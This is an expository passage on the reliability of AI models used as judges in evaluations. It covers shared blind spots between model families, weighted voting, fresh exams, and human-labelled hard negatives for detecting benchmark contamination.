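Using one model to reword test questions and another to judge them, as NVIDIA did, keeps the judge from being tested on its own rewordings. The two models may still be related in undisclosed ways. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the models. A developer can look for such links by comparing two models' mistakes on questions with known answers.

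Using judges from several families dilutes the biases of any one family, and weighting their votes can help further. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues studied 18 models from six families in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026). Giving less weight to judges whose errors resembled those of the other judges or of the model under evaluation made accuracy 3.5 points higher than a simple majority vote did. Kohli had less success with other voting methods, which closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

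Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), taking five votes instead of one from a small Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing model families didn't make the judges independent either when they all read the same prompt. Since every family has probably trained on the same public benchmarks, all the judges on a mixed panel may have learned the test.

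A judge can't have memorized test items that appeared after its training data ended. Yang and colleagues called in 2023 for fresh, one-time exams to evaluate models, and such exams could also test judges. If the judge was distilled from another model, the items must be newer than that model too, to ensure that the judge didn't inherit the answers. But a good result on new items doesn't show how the judge handles MMLU or GPQA, which it may have memorized. Comparing its errors on old and new items of similar difficulty would be more useful. In either case, judges could still share blind spots, because two judges can misread a new question in the same way.

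Hard negatives with human labels are the most useful addition, because they expose false positives whatever the cause. If a judge flags none of 300 look-alikes, its false-positive rate on texts of that kind is probably below 1%. Labels can also help correct a bias. On pairs of answers that people had compared, Li and colleagues reduced GPT-4's excess errors in favour of related models from 17.8 to 7.3 points with an adjustment based on held-out examples. When they changed the prompt instead, the figure was 18.3.

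Hard negatives don't measure a judge's false negatives, so a test also needs disguised copies of benchmark items that people have confirmed as contaminated. The people who label both sets must first agree on a definition of contamination. Their labels can't show what a student model picked up from its teacher model, because the training texts themselves are harmless.
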